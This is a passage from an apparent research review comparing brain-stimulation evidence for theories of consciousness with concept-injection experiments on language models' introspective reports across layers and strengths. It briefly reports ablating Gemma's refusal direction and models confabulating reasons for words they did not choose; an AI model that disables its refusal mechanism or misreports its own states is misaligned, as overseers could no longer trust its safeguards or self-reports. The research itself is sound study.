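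Proponents of global workspace theory must also explain why stimulating the posteromedial cortex evokes no reported experience, because the workspace includes parietal and cingulate association areas. Malach's localist view, that each cortical area specializes in its own kind of conscious content, fits the finding that stimulating the fusiform gyrus evokes faces and stimulating the prefrontal cortex evokes thoughts. It has more difficulty with the posteromedial region, which is active when people recall their own lives but doesn't evoke memories when stimulated.

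Smells evoked from orbitofrontal cortex and foreboding evoked from anterior cingulate cortex pose a difficulty for IIT, because both sites are outside the posterior hot zone. Raccah and colleagues conclude that the cingulate effects support neither workspace theory nor a posterior substrate. A defender of IIT can say that the current works by influencing posterior areas. But then the site of the electrode doesn't show where an experience arises, so flashes evoked from visual cortex don't show that experience arises there either.

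These results count more against the claim about the hot zone than against the core of IIT. Melloni and colleagues call the posterior location an auxiliary prediction and say that the substrate of consciousness lies primarily, though possibly not exclusively, in posterior cortex. Raccah and colleagues likewise say IIT predicts only that prefrontal stimulation should cause relatively few changes, which a handful of prefrontal effects can't refute.

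Clinical stimulation does not measure integrated information, which is what the core claim of integrated information theory is about. Calculating it exactly requires knowing how a system responds to every possible disturbance of its state. A system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ states, so 20 units have 1,048,576 and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A clinical pulse pushes an enormous number of neurons at once into a few unusual states, so it tests only a very small fraction of the possible disturbances.

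### The Cogitate experiment

Proponents of both theories agreed on a more direct comparison with researchers committed to neither, who formed the Cogitate consortium. Melloni and colleagues set out the plan, in which the two sides named their conflicting predictions and the results that would count against them before anyone collected data. Six laboratories without a stake in either theory ran the study, two for each recording method. The researchers held back half the data to check their findings.

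The consortium published its results in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for a few designated targets, so many of the pictures were irrelevant to the task. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography (which measures magnetic fields outside the head) or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

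| Prediction | Theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read the content of experience from prefrontal activity | Workspace | Yes for the picture's category, no for the direction a face was turned |
| Prefrontal cortex responds again when the picture disappears | Workspace | Generally no |
| Synchrony between frontal and visual areas depends on the content | Workspace | Some support |
| Posterior activity about the content lasts as long as the picture | IIT | Yes for category, no for direction |
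| Areas within posterior cortex stay synchronized | IIT | No |

The missing response at the end of the picture matters because workspace theorists had predicted one. However, Melloni and colleagues had predicted it only if the person consciously noticed that the picture had gone, and participants had little reason to attend to that moment. The failure to find information about a face's direction is harder to explain if prefrontal cortex holds detailed copies of what people see, since participants could presumably see which way a large, clear face was turned. It is less surprising if prefrontal cortex holds only pointers, because the detail can stay in visual cortex.

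The lack of lasting synchrony is the more serious failure for IIT. Its proponents expected areas that respond to faces or objects to synchronize with early visual areas, as a sign of the relations that bind an experience together. The recordings may have missed some synchrony, because patients' electrodes cover the cortex unevenly, and Stockart and colleagues note that occipital and parietal regions often have too few. But a test that both sides agreed on loses its value if either side can blame every failed prediction on the instruments.

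The experiment also had no condition in which people failed to see the pictures, so activity that lasted as long as a picture was visible may reflect either the experience or unconscious processing alongside it. The protocol included a second experiment in which distraction would make people miss some stimuli, but the 2025 paper reports only the first.

### What recordings can't settle

In stimulation studies, researchers change brain activity and check whether experience changes, whereas recordings show only that activity and experience occur together. An area may carry information about a face because the person sees it, because they are thinking about it, or because the information reached the area without contributing to the experience. Block notes that researchers can read visual content from posterior areas even in anesthetized animals.

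People can still think about a stimulus when they don't have to report it. Block illustrates this with a study by Sergent and colleagues (2021), who played faint vowels to people. In some sessions the listeners identified the vowels, and in others they did something unrelated. During the latter, the experimenters sometimes asked what was on the listeners' minds, and they chose "the sound" only 19 percent of the time. Widespread brain activity after a vowel predicted that they would choose "the sound".

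Sergent and colleagues took the activity as a sign that the person had become aware of the sound. Block replies that it may be a sign that the person was thinking about the sound. At some volumes, listeners identified about 95 percent of the vowels when that was their task, but mostly did not choose "the sound" when it wasn't. They may have heard many vowels in the background while thinking about something else, but the results don't establish this, because attending to vowels could itself make them easier to hear. Activity recorded without a report can therefore still be interpreted in either way.

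A failure to find information in the prefrontal cortex is also inconclusive. If the area uses pointers, a decoder could find no picture of a face there even though the person's awareness of the face depended on the area. Stimulation can test this dependence directly, because disturbing a pointer that awareness requires should change awareness, whether or not anyone can decode the pointer.

### The 2026 review of intracranial recordings

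Stockart and colleagues find 25 years of intracranial recordings broadly consistent with a correlate of visual consciousness in sensory areas beyond the primary visual cortex, but they don't favor any one theory. They add that this evidence can't confirm a localist theory, because such theories claim that posterior activity is sufficient for consciousness. Supporting that claim would require showing that no further activity, for example in the prefrontal cortex, is needed.

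One of their own studies illustrates the difficulty. In 29 patients, they trained a program to distinguish seen from unseen faces using brain activity recorded while patients pressed a button whenever they saw a face. They then applied it to recordings from patients who watched fainter and stronger faces without responding. The program could distinguish the two strengths from activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not from frontal or parietal activity.

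This result favors a posterior correlate, though Stockart and colleagues are right not to treat the null finding as proof that the front of the brain is uninvolved. Their electrodes averaged over large groups of neurons, so they could miss a pattern carried by only a few. In a separate study, fine electrodes in one person's posterior parietal cortex recorded neurons that tracked the strength of a touch even when the person gave no report.

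The timing results are clearer. Posterior areas generally carry information about a visible picture for as long as it lasts, while frontal areas respond briefly when it appears. The reviewers suggest that frontal areas may send short signals to help select what posterior areas represent. That would fit pointer theories and some other views in which higher areas influence lower ones. It would also explain why current delivered while a patient looks at an unchanging face rarely has an effect, although nobody has tested this. The review and the Cogitate study are not fully independent, because Liad Mudrik is an author of both and the review bases part of its account of timing on Cogitate's recordings.

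### An experiment that could separate the theories

The most useful predictions for a stimulation experiment concern brain activity just before a stimulus appears. According to Melloni and colleagues, workspace theorists expect high activity in prefrontal and parietal areas to make a person more likely to miss a new stimulus, because the workspace is already occupied. Proponents of IIT expect the state of posterior cortex to determine whether the person sees the stimulus, so raising the excitability of the areas that respond to faces should make a faint face easier to see.

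An experimenter could test both theories in patients who have electrodes in lateral prefrontal cortex and in the face areas of the temporal lobe. The patient would watch for a face faint enough to see about half the time. Just before the face appeared, the experimenter would either deliver no current or stimulate a prefrontal site, a face area or a comparison site, chosen at random for each trial. Some trials would contain no face. After each trial, the patient would say whether a face had appeared and then choose which of two faces it was. Other electrodes would record how far the current's effects spread.

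The blank trials are needed because current might only make a patient more reluctant to say yes. Detection theory separates reluctance from a loss of sensitivity with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A patient who reports 50 percent of the faces and gives false alarms on 10 percent of the blank trials has a d′ of 1.28. If prefrontal current lowers the hit rate to 30 percent and leaves false alarms at 10 percent, d′ falls to 0.76, and the patient has lost sensitivity. If false alarms also fall, to 2.5 percent, d′ is 1.44, and the patient has merely become more cautious.

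If prefrontal current lowered sensitivity while the posterior response to the face stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the view that posterior activity is enough. If current at many prefrontal sites disrupted local activity but never lowered sensitivity, workspace theorists could no longer attribute the lack of effect to the absence of a task, and would have to attribute it to redundancy. If the current also changed the posterior response, the result would be ambiguous, because the prefrontal cortex might matter only through its influence on vision. Stimulating the face area would not distinguish the theories, because both predict that current there would alter what the patient sees.

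Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 50 to 30 percent with 80 percent power would take about 90 face trials per condition if the trials were independent. That is many stimulations for one patient, so researchers would have to pool several patients and choose sites by the same rule in each. They would also have to exclude trials in which the current caused an after-discharge.

Even a clear loss of sensitivity would not settle whether prefrontal signals are part of the experience. They might only be necessary for seeing the face, as blood flow is. Michel hopes the brain doesn't work this way, because some posterior theories and the pointer version of workspace theory would then be very hard to tell apart.

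## At which layers and strengths models report an injected concept

Clinicians can stimulate only the sites where a patient already has electrodes, and only a few times each. An experimenter with access to a language model's activations can inject any concept at any layer and strength, and repeat the trial thousands of times. But the layer at which the model appears to detect injected concepts best depends heavily on how the experimenter scores its replies.

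### Lindsey's results with Claude

Anthropic published Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* on the web in October 2025, and a paper version followed in January 2026. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, Lindsey gave the same prompt about injected thoughts to nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, choosing concepts at random from a list of 50 words. The layers were spaced roughly evenly through each model, and the strengths were 1, 2, 4 and 8.

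Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false positives in control trials. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Twenty percent of 50 trials is only 10 successes, so the 95 percent interval is about 11 to 33 percent. Picking the best setting after seeing the results also tends to overstate the rate. If six settings all had a true success rate of 15 percent, the best of the six would show about 21 percent on average. A reworded prompt had a similar success rate, 18 percent of 50 trials, which makes a large overstatement less likely. That prompt invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so the similar rate is also evidence that the model does not report an injection just because doing so lets it use the injected word.

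The other Claude models succeeded less often, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. Lindsey also tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. These models often claimed injections in control trials, and none succeeded on injected trials more often than it raised false alarms.

### How the reply changes with the layer

At strength 2, Opus 4.1's success rate peaks sharply at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected the vector at later layers, the model sometimes used the concept word without claiming an injection, or claimed one only after using the word. This is what we would expect if a late injection mainly affects the choice of the next word, because the model has few layers left to detect anything unusual, but the vector can still push it towards saying the concept word. Most of the other Claude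 models also did best at a layer in their second half, though not always with such a sharp peak.

Two further experiments show that the best layer depends on the task. In the first, Lindsey showed the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's words. He asked the model either to say what word came to mind or to repeat the sentence. Opus 4.1 often did both correctly, and it did best at the same layer as before, two-thirds of the way through the model.

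The second experiment tested whether a model treats a word in its own reply as intended. Lindsey again asked what word came to mind on reading a sentence, but he wrote the model's answer himself, using a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it.

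This effect was largest when the vector was injected slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Injecting it about two-thirds of the way through the model, which had worked best before, had little effect. Lindsey also injected the vector for a different word to control for the effect of any disturbance. Injecting the right vector after the written-in word did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer depended on activity that came before the word. No single layer of Opus 4.1 is best for every report about its own states, and Lindsey suggests that different mechanisms handle the two tasks.

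### How the reply changes with strength

When the vector is too weak, the model usually says it detects nothing. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well for Opus 4.1. Above that range, the concept starts to dominate the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one. After "vegetables", it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", as if it ate food. At still higher strengths, the text is often garbled.

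The useful range varies by concept. Some concepts went undetected at strengths high enough for others, so a single threshold can't explain all the failures. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it detected some concepts in every category Lindsey tried, including famous people, countries and verbs.

Other models differ in which concepts they detect most and least often. In the open model Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues found the highest detection rates for concrete, distinctive things such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. Gemma never detected "irony" or "karma", but it also never detected "pillows" or "silk". Lederman and Mahowald's list of the ten concepts that Qwen3-235B detected most often includes "effect", "statement" and "situation", which are neither vivid nor emotional. A result based on 50 words may therefore depend on which words the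 researcher chose.

Opus 4.1 can also detect random vectors, but poorly. It noticed none until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length that works well for real concepts, and then it claimed an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The gap between this 9 percent and the 20 percent for real concepts understates the difference, because the model had to name a real concept but only had to claim an injection for a random vector, which has no known meaning. At strength 4, reversing the sign of every number in a concept vector worked about as well as using the original. The words the model named in these trials ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up.

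### Gemma3-27B

Macar and colleagues gave Gemma the same task with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 450 more. Of the settings they tried, layer 37 of 62 at strength 4 produced the most replies that both detected and named the concept. At this setting, the average detection rate was 38.2 percent, with no false positives. They ran 100 trials per concept, so random error in the overall rate is small.

Detection rates for individual concepts varied widely around that average. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts in at least 90 percent of trials and 63 in none. When it detected a concept, it named it correctly 47 to 66 percent of the time, depending on how easily it detected that concept. At those rates, Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept in roughly 18 to 25 percent of trials, close to Opus 4.1's rate. Gemma did best on this task among open models of similar size, so its rate is not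 typical of them.

Detection and naming depend on the layer in different ways. To measure naming separately, the team started Gemma's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish the sentence. Correct completions became more common towards the late layers, whereas detection was most common in the middle layers. The combined success rate is

P(detected and named) = P(detected) × P(named, given detected).

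The layer that scores best can depend on whether a study counts only detection or also requires the model to name the concept correctly. Suppose a model detects 50 percent of injected concepts at an early layer but correctly names only 20 percent of those, for a combined rate of 10 percent. At a middle layer it detects 38 percent and names 60 percent of those, for a combined rate of about 23 percent. At a late layer it detects 10 percent and names 80 percent of those, for a combined rate of 8 percent. Detection is best at the early layer, but the combined rate is highest at the middle one.

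Gemma's detection rate at layer 37 also rose with strength, from 10.8 percent at strength 2 to 38.2 percent at strength 4. The weaker vector still left a usable trace. After Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that makes it decline harmful requests, the model detected 63.8 percent of injections at strength 2, though it also raised false alarms in 7.3 percent of control trials. The strength at which a model starts to report an injection thus depends partly on how readily it makes such claims.

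The team also trained a single vector that they applied in every trial. It raised Gemma's detection rate for new concepts by up to 75 percentage points without adding false positives, but the pattern across layers stayed broadly the same.

A seemingly trivial detail of the prompt can also produce false reports. The team found no false positives in trials numbered 1 to 10, but calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report an injected thought about apples when nothing had been injected.

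### Two larger open models

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 plus 771 common nouns, into two much larger models. In Qwen3-235B, they tested every fifth layer from 20 to 90 at five strengths between 3.5 and 6, for a total of 61,575 trials. In Llama 3.1 405B, they tested every tenth layer from 20 to 90 at strengths from 3 to 11, and their main results use strengths 7 to 10.

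| | Detection, highest | Detection, lowest | Correct naming, highest | Correct naming, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% (layer 30) | 3.6% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 1.3% (layer 80) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% (layer 30) | 4.3% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) |

Both models detected injections best at layer 30, but Qwen named the injected concepts best at layer 70. Naming may peak later largely because the vector pushes the model to say the word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rates changed little, but it mentioned the concept much less often for injections at layer 50 and above.

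The exact percentages may be unreliable. For a later experiment, the paper reports Qwen's detection rates under the original prompt as 19.0 to 36.6 percent across layers 20 to 80, which matches neither the high of 53.9 percent nor the low of 3.6 percent. The grader, Claude 3 Haiku, was also told to be very lenient about naming and to accept, for example, "food" for "hamburger", so the naming rates are probably inflated compared with Lindsey's. A yes after injection at an early layer does not always show detection, because at many layers an injected model also answers yes when asked whether some other model has received a thought.

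### What happens when only coherent replies count

All these rates leave out incoherent replies, which Lindsey and Macar and colleagues count as failures. The two methods agree when nearly every reply is coherent and diverge when few are, as these invented results show:

| Setting | Trials | Coherent replies | Detections | Rate among coherent replies | Rate among all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
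| Middle layer, moderate strength | 100 | 95 | 38 | 40% | 38% |
| Late layer, moderate strength | 100 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8% |
| Middle layer, high strength | 100 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6% |

With the filter, the late layer looks as good as the middle one, and high strength looks best of all. Without it, both are far worse than the middle layer at moderate strength. The two rates are related by

rate among all trials = rate among coherent replies × share of replies that are coherent.

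The filter can therefore raise a rate but never lower it, and it raises rates most where the injection does the most damage. The filtered rate measures how often a model detects the injection when it can still answer, and the unfiltered rate measures how often the injection leads to a usable report.

In the real data, coherence fell sharply at layers 65 to 75 in Qwen and 50 to 60 in Llama. It collapsed in Qwen from layer 80 onward at strength 6, and almost completely in Llama at strength 11. Qwen's replies were mostly coherent at early layers and moderate strengths, so excluding incoherent replies did not create Qwen's detection peak at layer 30. Counting those replies as failures would make the decline at later layers steeper.

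Qwen's naming peak at layer 70 is less certain because it falls within the range where coherence drops. If only half of the replies there were coherent, the naming rate of 13.9 percent would be about 7 percent of all trials, and another layer might have the highest rate.

Lederman and Mahowald kept a strength in their main results only if at least 5 percent of replies were coherent at every layer and detection reached at least 25 percent at some layer. With 821 trials, 5 percent is about 41 replies, so a rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The second condition excludes strengths at which Llama seldom detected anything, so its 31.7 percent average covers only strengths already known to work fairly well.

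### The best layers by relative depth

Layer 30 is near the middle of a 62-layer model but in the first quarter of a 126-layer model. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives a relative depth, which allows a rough comparison across models. According to their developers, Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

| Model and source | What the model had to do | Best layer | Relative depth | Strength | Rate |
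|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Detect and name | Given only as a fraction | About 67% | 2 or 4 | About 20% of all trials |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Accept a written-in word as intended | Given only as a fraction | Just over 50% | Varied from 1 to 16 | Not a detection rate |
| Gemma3-27B (Macar and colleagues) | Detect and name | 37 of 62 | 60% | 4 | Roughly 18–25% of all trials |
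| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Detect | 30 of 94 | 32% | 3.5–6 | 53.9% of coherent replies |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Name correctly | 70 of 94 | 74% | 3.5–6 | 13.9% of coherent replies |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Detect | 30 of 126 | 24% | 7–10 | 31.7% of coherent replies |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | Name correctly | 30 of 126 | 24% | 7–10 | 12.9% of coherent replies |

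Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. In the Opus and Gemma results, a reply counts only if it names the injected concept correctly, and Qwen's best layer is also late under this criterion. Macar and colleagues used layer 75, 80 percent of the way through the model, for their own Qwen experiments and found moderate detection at strength 4, even though they counted incoherent replies as failures.

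Llama does not fit this explanation, because it both detected and named concepts best 24 percent of the way through its layers. It detected them worst at layer 70, which is 56 percent of the way through and close to Gemma's best depth. The Llama sweep ended at layer 90, leaving the last 29 percent of the model untested. These results don't support a general rule that models detect injections best two-thirds of the way through.

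The number of layers left above the injection may be a better scale than relative depth, if detection takes a certain number of processing steps. The peaks also differ on this scale, with 25 layers left above Gemma's best layer, 64 above Qwen's best layer for detection and 96 above Llama's.

### Why strength 4 is not the same in every model

The best strengths in the table run from 2 to 10, but this doesn't mean that Llama needs a disturbance several times larger than Claude does. All three studies multiply a raw concept vector by the strength, and the length of that vector depends on the model and the layer. A more comparable measure is the length of the added vector relative to the activation it changes:

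r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the concept vector, ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation and α is the strength. Suppose a typical activation in model A has length 100 and the concept vector has length 20. Strength 4 gives r = 80/100 = 0.8. In model B the lengths are 1,000 and 50, so strength 4 gives r = 200/1,000 = 0.2. Model B would need strength 16 to get an equally large disturbance relative to its activations.

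The same problem affects comparisons between layers of one model. If vectors and activations grow at different rates from layer to layer, a fixed strength is a different relative dose at each layer. A peak in the layer curve could then occur partly because the dose at that layer happened to be about right. Testing several strengths at every layer, as these studies did, reduces but does not remove this problem.

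Vector lengths also vary between concepts. Gemma's vectors at layer 37 have an average length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982. At strength 4, a concept one standard deviation below average adds a vector of length 14,728, and one a standard deviation above adds 22,584. But length explains little about which concepts Gemma detects. Macar and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.15) between length and detection. Normalizing the vectors would remove the differences in length, but "garlic" and "silk" would probably still have very different detection rates, because a vector's direction also matters. Lindsey's random vectors show this too, since they seldom led to a report even when they were very long.

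### Choosing the setting on separate data

For each model, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tests strengths 1 to 8 at every layer in a chosen range, with 1,000 injected trials for each pair of layer and strength. It selects the pair at which the model most accurately identifies the position of the injection, breaking ties by lower strength and then by earlier layer. The final tests use separate data, so a lucky result during this calibration cannot inflate the final accuracy.

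The study then keeps only the 300 concepts that the model located best during calibration, so its results would probably be lower for a random sample of words. Lindsey's 50 random words better show how often detection works in general, while this procedure is better suited to studying how detection works when it succeeds.

### Newer models and models that see images

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the method to models that take both images and text, to test whether they can tell an injected concept from something in the picture. Besides Gemma3-27B, it tests five models with 150 concepts, using three layers and two strengths for each model. The best layer was 16 for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, 18 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 20 for InternVL3.5-8B and 21 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The best strength was 1.3 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 0.8 for the other four.

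None of these five models named the injected concept more often than it would have if the vector had only made it more likely to say the word. A model's best layer therefore means little here, since it is only the highest of six results that show no ability to identify the injection. Newer models are not automatically better at this task. However, six settings per model could miss a narrow peak, and most of the five models are much smaller than Gemma3-27B, so the study does not show what the largest recent models can do.

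Its results for Gemma show that where an injection begins in the text matters as well as the layer. With injections at layer 37, Gemma reported seeing the injected concept in 22.7 percent of trials when the injection began at the tokens that open its reply, but in only 6.0 percent when the injection began earlier in the conversation.

When a visual concept was injected at the tokens that represent the image, Gemma reported seeing it if the injection was at layers 5 to 21, but not at layers 29 or 37, even though layer 37 is where Gemma is best at reporting an injected word as a thought. Gemma almost never described the visual concept as injected.

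## When an early-layer effect is only a bias towards answering yes

An injection can make a model say yes to "Do you detect an injected thought?" even if the model has detected nothing, because some injected vectors make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. A plot of the model's detection claims by layer then shows where an injection disturbs its answers most, but readers could easily mistake it for a plot of where the model detects injections.

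### How an injection can change the answer to any question

Before it picks a token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. For a yes-or-no question, the important quantity is the difference

L = logit(yes) − logit(no).

If we consider only those two answers, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

When the yes logit minus the no logit is 0, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering yes. At −4, the chance is about 2 percent. When models are asked about injected thoughts, this difference usually starts well below zero.

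An injection might raise L because the model detects it, or because the injection disturbs later layers in a way that weakens "no" on any question. To distinguish these, experimenters inject the same vector at the same layer and strength but ask a control question whose answer is plainly no, such as "Is the Earth flat?" If L rises equally on both questions, the rise on the detection question is not evidence of detection.

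Control questions can show how an injection affects the model's answers in general, which control trials can't do because they have no injection.

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) made an early comparison between the introspection question and the control question in the open model Mistral 22B. As he varied the injection layer and strength, the effect followed the same pattern on both questions. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way, including some with only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A layer profile can therefore be real and repeatable without having anything to do with detection.

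### Layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B

*Detecting the Disturbance* has the most detailed figures, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 32 layers. The researchers injected a vector at the words of one short sentence and asked the model to answer YES or NO to whether it had detected an injected thought there. They used ten concepts, ten sentences, eight layers and five strengths.

Without an injection, L was −3.96. The researchers subtracted this baseline from every result, so the adjusted accuracy treats a rise above −3.96 as a detection even if the model still prefers "no". Guessing would give 50 percent. The table shows part of their results, with the shifts in L averaged over all five strengths:

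| Layer | Accuracy, strength 1 | Accuracy, strength 3 | Accuracy, strength 5 | Shift, detection question | Shift, control questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | +1.65 | +1.66 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 49.6% | 54.7% | 70.1% | +0.49 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 50.6% | 53.0% | 59.0% | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 50.7% | 50.9% | 51.3% | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| 30 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 49.8% | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.02 |

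The accuracy columns look like nearly perfect detection at layer 0 that fades by the middle of the model. But take layer 0 at strength 5. The injection raised L on the detection question by 3.19, to

−3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77,

which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of "yes", up from about 2 percent. The typical answer was therefore still "no". On the control questions the same injection raised L by 3.22. Subtracting one shift from the other leaves

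3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03,

so the model moved no further towards "yes" when the question was about injected thoughts than when it was about, say, breathing underwater.

The detection and control shifts were also almost equal across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, with an average difference of −0.01 ± 0.03. This near-equality rules out detection. The two shifts also correlated at r = 0.999, but that alone would not rule out detection, because the correlation would be just as high if the detection shift were always twice the control shift.

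The size of the injected vector relative to the model's own activations may explain much of the decline with depth. The researchers normalized every vector, and activations in models of this kind usually grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so strength 5 is probably a much larger disturbance at layer 0 than at layer 20.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by three of the same researchers (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), also reports a correlation of 0.999. It uses the same model, layers and strengths, and its average difference (−0.006 ± 0.033) matches the earlier figure after rounding, so it is not an independent replication. The paper is also inconsistent. Its main text concludes that the answers reflect a general bias, but an appendix gives exactly the same two numbers for a different set of layers and strengths and concludes that the answers reflect "genuine sensitivity". The main text's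 conclusion is the one that follows from nearly equal shifts, but the inconsistency is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

### Tasks that a push towards "yes" cannot solve

A model can't benefit from a bias towards "yes" if the answer is a number. In the localization task of *Detecting the Disturbance*, the prompt lists ten numbered sentences, and the experimenter injects a vector at one of them. The model's reply already begins with a statement that it detects an injected thought, and the model only has to supply the sentence number. If an injection raised the logits of all ten numbers equally, the highest would stay the highest:

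argmax(s₁ + c, …, s₁₀ + c) = argmax(s₁, …, s₁₀).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the logits of the ten numbers, c is the shift common to all of them, and argmax picks the number with the highest logit. The researchers also injected the concept at each of the ten positions in turn, so a bias towards the first or last sentence would not improve accuracy.

Llama 3.1 8B chose the right sentence 88 percent of the time at layer 2 and strength 5, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Accuracy was 76 percent at layer 3 and strength 5, and 65 percent at layer 4 and strength 8. From layer 11 to layer 20, the last layer tested, accuracy was at or below chance.

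In a second task, the experimenter injected the same concept at two sentences with different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The experimenter ran every pair twice, swapping the strengths the second time, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50 percent. At layer 3, the model was right 83 percent of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73 percent for strengths 2 and 6. Accuracy over layers 15 to 30 averaged 47 percent.

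So the early layers do matter in this model, but for a different ability from the one the yes-or-no question seemed to measure. In both tasks, the model is told that an injection has taken place and has to say where it was or how strong it was. A model could therefore pass them without being able to say whether an injection had happened.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* comes closer to testing both, because its localization task includes trials without an injection, where the correct answer is that there was none. All three models beat the 10 percent expected from guessing, even when the researchers shuffled the labels of the ten positions. Accuracy stayed low when the concept word was written into the text without an injection, so the models weren't just finding an odd word. Random vectors of the same length gave below-chance accuracy, so a large disturbance was not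 enough either. However, performance varied considerably with the choice and order of the labels.

Hahami and colleagues ran the two tasks on six small models from the Llama and Gemma 4 families. At each model's best layer and strength, accuracy at locating the injection among five sentences was about 65 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 88 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. On strength comparison with abstract concepts, the three Gemma models scored about 85, 90 and 95 percent, in order of size.

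These are peak scores, and the averages are far lower. In a version with ten sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 100 percent at its best setting but averaged 16.8 percent over all layers and strengths. The smallest Llama averaged 30.2 percent on strength comparison, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Either it systematically chose the weaker injection or the scoring failed at some settings.

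The same team then trained the models on localization examples. Always injecting at layer 3 during training raised the smallest Llama's average localization score from 9.6 to 28.2 percent, while picking the layer at random each time raised it to 60.6 percent. The layers at which a model can locate an injection therefore depend partly on its training. Hahami and colleagues also say that the skill carried over to strength comparison, where the best version's average rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, which is barely above guessing.

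### A push towards "yes" or a loss of confidence?

Injection can also mislead without biasing a model towards "yes". In *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan (2026) proposes that injection makes models less confident in general (raising entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers), so that strong preferences for either answer shrink towards zero. Sridharan tested 14 open models from five families, injecting 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths.

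His first test subtracts the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question, as in the worked example above. The average over the 14 models was 0.013, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 0.16. This average is a poor guide to any one model because the results varied widely. The result was +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and +3.27 for Llama-3B, but −2.83 for Qwen-32B and −2.79 for OLMo-7B.

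Sridharan found that a question's baseline predicts much of its shift. The stronger a model's initial "no", the further an injection moved it towards "yes". This weakens the subtraction test itself. Suppose an injection multiplies every yes–no difference by k. The result of the subtraction is then

(k − 1) × (baseline of detection question − baseline of control question).

If k is 0.5 and the baselines are −8 for the detection question and −2 for the control question, the first moves up by 4 and the second by 1. The test gives +3, although the model has detected nothing. If the baselines are swapped, it gives −3. Large scores in either direction could arise this way, so the control works only if both questions start from similar baselines.

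Sridharan reversed the question to separate a loss of confidence from a push towards "yes". He asked whether the trial was a control with no injection, and compared the answers with those to obvious "yes" questions such as "Is the Earth round?" A general push towards "yes" would strengthen the correct answers to the obvious questions, while a loss of confidence would weaken them. In several models, including Gemma-27B, Qwen-8B and Qwen-235B, injection moved these answers towards "no", but in Mistral-123B it moved them further towards "yes". In Qwen-14B, injection made the model more likely to say that the trial was a control, the opposite of what detection would produce.

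Loss of confidence is consistent with many of these results, but not with those from the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where the model already preferred "no" by 3.96 and an injection increased that preference by about 0.4. Sridharan also did not measure the entropy of the models' full output.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) has the model begin its answer with 1 if it believes it received no thought and 2 if it believes it did. This removes any effect tied to the word "yes", but a model that became less sure of everything would still shift from a confident 1 towards 2.

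### Do near-zero false positives answer the objection?

Claude and several open models almost never report an injection on control trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B had no false positives even with a prompt that let them talk about a concept of their choice instead, or with one that included a warning to be cautious and a statement that only 20 percent of trials had an injection. They still detected injections at a moderate rate with both prompts. By contrast, the base version of Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 percent of control trials and about 40 percent of injected ones.

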